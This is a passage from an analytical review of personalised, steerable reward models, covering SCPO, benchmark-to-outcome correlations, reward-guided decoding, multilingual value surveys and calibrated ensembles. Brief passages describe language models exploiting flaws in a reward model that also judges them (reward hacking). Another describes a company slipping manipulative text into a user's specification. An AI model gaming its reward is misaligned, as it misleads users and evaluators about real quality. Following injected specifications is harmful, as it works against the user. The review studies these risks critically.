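| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Both | 62.7% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Both, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

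The best version of SCPO scored 1.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the same country's data for OpenAssistant, and 0.1 points higher for Tülu 3. Oh and colleagues report that SCPO beats ordinary fine-tuning in six of seven countries with OpenAssistant, but they count the best of several versions for each country. The version with both steps and untuned settings wins in three countries. With tuned settings, it wins in five.

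Their largest gain, almost 7 points, is for Mexico. The Mexican percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 122 pairs, so this gain would be roughly eight pairs.

The choice of which examples to keep does seem to affect accuracy. Oh and colleagues' filter gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 60.3% when they chose the same amount of data at random. Training also needed fewer examples, since the filter kept only a third to a half of the data.

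The middle column is the most informative about steering, since a country-specific model is useful mainly where people in that country disagree with the global model. The tuned version matches their choices in only 29% of these cases. Oh and colleagues warn that a higher figure isn't necessarily better, because some of these choices may be errors and a model can become too skewed towards them. For Mexico, the untuned version with both steps got 55% of these choices right, compared with 34% for ordinary fine-tuning. But on the choices that the global model already gets right, the overall figures imply that its accuracy was about 80%, compared with 86% for ordinary fine-tuning.

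Oh and colleagues also used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries. They converted each reward model's scores into a distribution over the answers and measured how similar it was to each country's actual distribution, where 100 is a perfect match. SCPO averaged 89.7 over four countries, compared with 83.0 for the global model and 83.3 for GPO.

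This looks like the strongest result for SCPO, but the comparison has gaps. The four countries are ones where SCPO had already done best on PRISM, and there is no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. The gains over the global model in Chile (9.5 points), Mexico (8.6) and Canada (9.0) are also suspiciously similar, while Australia lost 0.3. SCPO could bring scores closer to almost any divided population simply by making them more even. Testing the Chilean model against Canadian answers would show whether it had learned anything specific to Chile.

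All the PRISM data in this study is in English, so it may not represent what Chileans or Mexicans prefer in Spanish. Karl would get his country's reward model even if he disagreed with most of its people, which is a common problem with labels.

### What the methods need and how well the tests isolate steering

The table compares what a user has to supply with the main evidence for each method.

| Method | What it needs from the user | Does the correct response change with the specification? |
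|---|---|---|
| ICRM | A few past choices, ideally eight or more | Yes, with reversed labels; no, on RM-Bench |
| RewardAnything | A written principle | Not for the same set of responses |
| VPL, PAL, GPO and SynthesizeMe, as adapted | Past questions | No |
| Comparative regression | A number for each attribute that matters | Usually |
| SCPO | Their country, plus other people's choices from that country | No, each country's test uses its own participants' choices |

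ICRM and comparative regression therefore have the best evidence of steering. On Personalized RewardBench and PRISM, the models predict held-out preferences better, but some of the gains could come from judging responses better in general rather than from steering. Testing on the PRISM choices that the global model gets wrong partly addresses this, but it doesn't show that the Chilean model suits Chileans better than the Mexican model would.

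The methods also differ in how easily a user could correct a mistake. Karl can rewrite a principle or raise a number. If ICRM wrongly infers from his choices that he likes short answers, he can add an example in which he chose a long one. He can't read a hidden vector, and he can do little about a model trained on data from his country except ask for a different one.

Researchers could compare the methods directly by stating the same preferences in several forms. The simulated users that Ghate and colleagues built would be a good start, because these users' survey answers could supply example choices, written principles and numerical targets. If every method then judged the same mirrored pairs, differences in accuracy would be much easier to attribute to the methods.

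## From a steerable reward model to systems for users worldwide

Karl sees only the answer, not the reward model's scores that helped select it or train the model that wrote it. A reward model that ranks prepared pairs of answers correctly for him is therefore useful only if it also leads to better answers.

### Whether higher accuracy leads to better answers

Ma and colleagues tested this with six classifiers, three from the Skywork series and three from the InternLM2 series. They used each one to improve the answers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, through best-of-16 selection. Separately, they trained the small model on each classifier's scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger Qwen model then judged how well the answers met each user's rubric.

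The table averages the results over the three subjects. Higher scores are better.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the pairs | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |
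| None | – | 0.1363 | 0.1363 |

Ma and colleagues compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and averages 0 when they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For best-of-16, the differences are 0, 3, 0, 0, 1 and 4, so the squares add up to 26 and ρ = 1 − 156/210 = 0.2571. For PPO, ρ is 0.3714.

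Neither value is distinguishable from zero. Of the 720 ways to order six models, 237 (33%) have a correlation of at least 0.2571 with any given ranking, and 179 (25%) have one of at least 0.3714. With six models, a correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Ma and colleagues nevertheless call accuracy on their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a language model. They support this with narrow confidence intervals for each classifier's accuracy, but those intervals reflect the roughly 1,000 questions per subject, while the correlations are based on only six classifiers.

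Measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking look much better, at up to 0.93 out of 1, largely because InternLM2-7B came first in all three columns. By chance alone, the most accurate of six models would also come first in a second ranking one time in six. Two older sets of personalised pairs had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, lower than the new benchmark's, but with six models this difference is no more reliable than the correlations themselves.

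The accuracy figures are a little unstable too. In their check with rephrased responses, Ma and colleagues list different accuracies for the same classifiers on the original responses, such as 62.0% instead of 68.5% for the largest Skywork model. With the accuracies from that check, the best-of-16 correlation would be 0.43.

The strangest result is that InternLM2-1.8B, the least accurate classifier, came second in both tests. On arts questions it chose the right response from a pair only 48.5% of the time, yet the answers it picked from the 16 candidates scored higher than those picked by any other classifier. Length might explain this, because longer answers tend to cover more of a rubric's points. A classifier that favored them would do well however poorly it predicted the user's preferences. Always picking the longest of the 16 answers would be a useful comparison.

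Ma and colleagues also set the KL coefficient to 0 in PPO training, which removes the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. In 7 of the 18 combinations of classifier and subject, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. With the largest Skywork classifier, the trained model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society and culture. Such swings suggest that some training runs collapsed. If so, the PPO ranking partly reflects which runs collapsed.

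The study also says little about steering as such, because the classifiers apparently had no user profiles here either.

### Personal reward models that guide the writing

Training a separate language model for every user would be very expensive. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied a cheaper way to use a personal reward model, called reward-guided decoding. At each step, the language model proposes several likely next tokens, and the system picks the token v with the highest

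ln π(v) + λ · r(v)

where π(v) is the token's probability, r(v) is the reward model's score for it and λ is the weight of the reward. Suppose an answer to Karl has reached "what matters most is your", and the log-probabilities are −1.0 for "family" and −1.5 for "friends". If his reward model scores the two words 0.2 and 0.9, and λ is 1, the totals are −0.8 and −0.6, so the system writes "friends".

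Rezk and colleagues measured how often this combined score ranked a user's preferred response higher, and called the result policy accuracy. On a dataset of summaries in different styles, a method called LoRE had a reward model accuracy of 82.6% and a policy accuracy of 81.0%. Another method had a reward model accuracy of 76.8% but a policy accuracy of only 55.1%, below the 64.6% that the language model reached with no reward model. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was between 0.08 and 0.31 for the two accuracies, so they rank a pair of reward models in the same order only about 54–66% of the time. The correlation is imprecise because the comparison covers fewer than ten methods, but a developer could hardly use reward model accuracy to choose between them.

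Personalised reward models had trouble predicting individual users' choices even before they were used to guide writing. On PRISM, the best of seven personalised methods was right 62.7% of the time, compared with 64.5% for a single model trained on everyone's choices.

Rezk and colleagues also compared generated text with what users had written. Their dataset, Pref-LaMP, contains researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. They scored the generated titles with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a generated title shares with the real one. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the general reward model had an accuracy of 85.0% and LoRE had 65.6%, but their ROUGE-1 scores were 45.96 and 45.97. Without any reward model, the score was 45.46. These similar scores suggest that the reward models barely affected which words the system chose.

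However, Pref-LaMP is a doubtful test of personal preference. The rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper on a similar subject, so anyone who read the abstract would reject it. The pairs are therefore close to fixed preference data, which probably explains how a reward model with no information about the user reached 85%.

Rezk and colleagues got the best results without a reward model, by putting eight relevant examples of a user's preferences in the prompt of the 7-billion-parameter language model. This raised the score to 48.90. With a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, the same method did slightly worse than using no examples. If larger models can adapt to a user this way, a steerable reward model may be less useful for writing each answer than for training language models to use profiles and checking whether they do.

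Pairwise accuracy might also matter more for best-of-N selection than for guided decoding. Best-of-N selection requires a reward model to rank complete responses, which is what pairwise accuracy measures. Guided decoding requires useful scores for unfinished sentences, which most reward models never learned to give. Rezk and colleagues ruled out best-of-N selection as too slow.

Evidence from ordinary reward models also suggests that benchmark scores don't reliably predict how well the trained language model will perform. In a synthetic setting, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it. *R-Align* (2026) compares two LLM judges with similar scores on three benchmarks of fixed preferences. Both gave steadily rising rewards during training,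 but the performance of the language model trained with one of them collapsed on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks. Zhou and Li say they did not test whether reward models that score high on their own benchmark produce better language models.

### Who should judge the result

Some evaluations hide this problem by using the same reward model to guide the text and to judge it. A system that has learned to exploit that reward model's mistakes will then score well. Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to compare text it had guided with text written without it. The general reward model scored the guided titles higher 99.9% of the time, although they were only about half a point closer to the real ones. Another model, GenARM, scored its guided titles higher 99.8% of the time, even though they were slightly further from the real ones.

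Using a different judge helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes training language models with a personalised reward model and having three LLMs rate the results from 1 to 5 for personal fit, but it is unclear how well LLM judges like these can themselves be steered. Ma and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human annotators on which response was better in 97.5% of their benchmark pairs, but they had built those pairs to differ as much as possible in how well they met the rubric, so agreement could be lower on 16 similar answers from one small model.

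A more direct test would apply the idea of mirrored pairs to generated answers. Ruth and Karl would ask the same question, and the system would write an answer for each of them. Each would then see both answers, without labels, and choose one. If steering works, each should choose the answer written for them more than half the time. A general improvement in quality would not affect the result much, because both answers come from the same system.

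### When none of the candidates suits the user

A reward model can only choose among the answers it receives. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that language models often produce nothing a traditional user would want. One of their examples is the message "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer to hear that healing takes time.

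Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model to each everyday prompt, and a GPT-4o judge compared each answer with a balanced one on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. Averaged over models, at least one of the four answers expressed traditional values for 15% of prompts and survival values for 30%. So even a perfectly steerable reward model choosing among four answers could give a traditional user a traditional answer for only 15% of these prompts. Sampling sixteen answers, or four such sets, would raise the figure to at most 1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48%. It would probably be lower, because the prompts that rarely produce a traditional answer would still not produce one.

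Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, but asking for variety did. When Zhang and colleagues told one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", without naming any values, coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. The models could evidently write such answers but seldom did so by default.

This also affects training. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM and had their judge choose the response that best fitted one of the four values, as if labelling data for a user who held it. They then used four methods, including DPO and reinforcement learning, to try to move Llama models towards that value. The fine-tuned models beat the unmodified versions only slightly more often than chance when trained on the original PRISM responses, which came from 21 models, but about 70–90% of the time when trained on responses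 written to be diverse. The same judge labelled the data and evaluated the results, so these win rates may be too high. The comparison between datasets is more trustworthy because the judge was the same for both.

### Other languages and other values

Nearly all the tests of steerability described so far use English. For a broader study by Zhang and colleagues, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each sample to the country's population on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person saw 20 of 60 translated prompts and chose among four responses to each: one at each end of a value dimension, a balanced one and a default response from Llama.

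People's preferences varied widely within every country, and their average scores clustered around the balanced response. Some of this variation is probably noise. If the prompts were divided evenly, each person saw only about seven per axis. If people chose at random among responses coded 0, 0.5 and 1, their average scores would center on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a moderate lean in one person's score could easily be due to chance.

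The 21 language models varied much less. In English, all of them favoured secular and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both axes. The models' leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Someone in India could therefore get answers that reflect different values depending on whether they wrote in Hindi or English. Language then works like a demographic label the user didn't choose to give, and it can likewise misrepresent individuals, because many Hindi speakers are secular.

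These results concern what language models write, and reward models might not shift in the same way. Testers could check by stating Karl's profile in English or Hindi and presenting the question and responses in either language. His preferred response should stay the same in all four combinations. Style preferences would need more thought, because languages express them differently. For example, Hindi and French speakers choose between formal and familiar words for "you", a choice English no longer offers. Translating an English instruction to be warm might leave it unclear which word to use.

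Another limit is that the Inglehart-Welzel axes, which come from survey research, don't cover all variation in values, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if training fails to pick up even these broad, well-known differences, it will probably miss subtler ones. But a reward model that follows these axes might still fail on duties to elders, caste or how to mourn, which the axes capture poorly if at all. About 30% of the prompts in the survey covered two other dimensions, individual versus collective values and gender roles.

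Zhang and colleagues also released a large dataset called Community Alignment, which uses their method for producing diverse responses. The table compares it with PRISM.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least 10 annotators | None | 2,582 |

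The last row matters most for testing steerability. When ten people judge the same responses and disagree, their choices form mirrored pairs, so no one has to write artificial profiles. A person's other choices can serve as the specification. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. One praised a response for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace".

The dataset covers only five countries, none in Africa or East Asia. Its annotators worked through a data-labelling platform, so they may not be typical of their countries, even though Zhang and colleagues provide subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

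### How far a system should follow its user

The main argument for steering is that a system that ignores Karl's values isn't neutral, because it applies whatever leaning its developers and data have given it. Ziems and colleagues observe that most users have little influence over the design of language models. They list some ways users can adjust these models, such as fine-tuning, stored memories and shared banks of community knowledge, but these mostly work within choices others have already made.

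The privacy objection is strongest when a system infers a user's profile instead of asking for it. Ziems and colleagues note that many people whose writing helped train language models never consented and don't know about it. People could also be profiled from their chats without their knowledge or consent. Karl's messages also describe his parents and brother, who never agreed to appear in his profile. Letting Karl see his profile and delete lines from it would protect him, but it wouldn't protect his family.

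Privacy and accuracy may conflict less than one would expect. In the test with survey profiles, reward models did far better with the few relevant facts than with 200 statements. A system could therefore store nothing and ask Karl one question when it needs to, such as whether he wants help declining his parents' invitation. This would be less convenient for him, and some people would prefer a system that remembers.

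Another objection is that a steered system will tell people what they already believe. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) warns that extreme personalisation could reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation. It refers to "personalization within bounds", a proposal by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues to let users shape a system within limits that apply to everybody.

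One such limit could separate values from beliefs about facts. The World Values Survey includes questions about both. Karl's view that friends are very important is a value, and he is the authority on it. Whether immigrants increase crime is partly a factual question, and a user's answer to it is not a good reason to reward a response that repeats the claim. A profile built from the whole survey mixes the two, so a reward model could get a high steerability score partly by favoring what the user believes over what the evidence supports. Benchmark designers could label the two kinds of statement and report them separately, since many cases are clear even though some are hard to classify.

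Users don't always want agreement, even on questions of value. Someone deciding whether to move abroad may be better served by an answer that takes their priorities seriously and also mentions what they might regret. In that case, the profile should affect which considerations get the most weight in the answer, without removing the others.

Manipulation is a different danger, because it can work against the user's own aims. A reward model has no way to identify who wrote the specification s it receives. Karl could write that he values his friends, but a company could add that he buys things when he feels guilty about his parents. A reward model that follows specifications well would follow the company's addition too. Errors are also harder to spot in a personal system. When a language model learns to exploit a flaw in a shared reward model, many people see the result and some will complain.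 Only Karl sees the answers that exploit a flaw in his own reward model, and he may well find them pleasing.

Safety gives the clearest case for a limit that no profile can move. The reward model from Hong and colleagues usually preferred harmful or dishonest responses when its examples did, which is good steering in a test but would be a serious fault in a public chatbot. A developer could deal with it by using two reward models and choosing the answer y with the highest

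r(x, y, s), among answers for which g(x, y) ≥ c

where g is a safety score and c is the lowest acceptable value. Since g never receives the profile, nothing in the profile can change it. This is easy to apply in best-of-N selection, though the system needs a fallback if every candidate fails.

The drawback is that g applies one set of values to everybody, and someone has to choose them. Some limits also depend on facts about the user. A detailed answer about drug doses may be right for a doctor and dangerous for somebody in crisis. A system can take Karl's word that he likes short answers, because nobody is harmed if he is wrong. It has more reason to doubt an unverified claim to be a doctor, so such claims probably shouldn't reach the reward model in the same form as preferences.

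### Reward models that disagree as people do

Halpern and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no profile. They use several reward models, called an ensemble, and give each one a weight. For any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer A should match the share of people who prefer A. Halpern and colleagues call this pairwise calibration. If the weights add up to p̂ and the true share is p*, the calibration error is

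ε = the average of (p̂ − p*)² over prompts and pairs of responses

Suppose 73% of people prefer response A on the family question. One reward model with a weight of 0.73 could rank A first, and another with a weight of 0.27 could rank B first. The error on this pair would then be 0. A single reward model has to rank one response first. If it ranks A first, p̂ is 1 and the error is 0.27² ≈ 0.07.

A small ensemble is enough, for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't need to question everybody. If we draw k people at random and give each one a reward model that copies their preferences, the share of the k who prefer A estimates the true share, p*, with an average squared error of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, that is at most 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points or less. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that an ensemble whose size grows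 in proportion to 1/ε can achieve an error of ε, however large the population.

Such an ensemble provably exists, but Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact preference figures for every pair of responses. This means that no known method is fast in every case. In practice, they add reward models one at a time and train each new one on the errors that remain. They report that the resulting ensemble has a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model, though this is a weak baseline because a single ranking has to treat a 73–27 split as 100–0.

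The method doesn't require knowing which annotator made which choice, which is good for privacy, but populations with different combinations of views can produce the same percentages. If people split evenly on family and on immigration, the two questions might divide them into the same halves or quite different ones. An ensemble can match both percentages with combinations of views that hardly anyone holds, and then no member would suit Karl.

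Halpern and colleagues also want to leave out extreme reward models, and they prove that under certain conditions this worsens calibration only slightly. They define an outlier by how often it disagrees with people in general, compared with the reward model that disagrees least. This definition can exclude ordinary minority views. Suppose the same 73% of people are the majority in every comparison. A reward model that copies them disagrees with a randomly chosen person 27% of the time, and one that copies the other 27% disagrees 73% of the time. If the threshold is twice the minimum, the minority's reward model counts as an outlier. Removing it would leave only the majority's view, which is the problem that the ensemble was meant to solve. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at that threshold, and a developer who wants to exclude harmful views would do better to define them by their content.

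An ensemble and a steerable reward model solve different problems. The table shows how often people would get the answer they prefer on the family question if 73% are like Ruth and 27% are like Karl.

| System | People like Ruth | People like Karl | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 100% | 0% | 73% |
| Calibrated ensemble, with a member drawn at random | 73% | 27% | 61% |
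| Steering that is right 75% of the time | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect steering | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Drawing an ensemble member at random satisfies the fewest people, but it sometimes gives the minority's answer. This is valuable when a system produces stories, images or ideas for a whole society rather than for one person's request. Halpern and colleagues describe two other uses for an ensemble. The system can show answers based on several members side by side, or it can choose the member that best matches the user's declared preference. Choosing a member this way is a coarse form of steering, with a few settings instead of a full profile. They see the small number of settings as an advantage because it limits how closely a system can tailor itself to one person.

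Steering with 75% accuracy, as in the third row, barely improves on the majority's answer overall, though it makes a great difference to Karl. On a question where 90% of people agree, the same steering would lower overall satisfaction from 90% to 75%. A system should therefore depart from the common answer only when the profile gives fairly strong evidence that the user is an exception.

Neither approach avoids the shortage of varied answers. Calibration is averaged over pairs of responses from the base language model. If that model rarely writes traditional answers, they hardly affect the average, so an ensemble can be almost perfectly calibrated and still rank them badly. Measuring calibration on responses written to express diverse values, like those in Community Alignment, would reveal the error.
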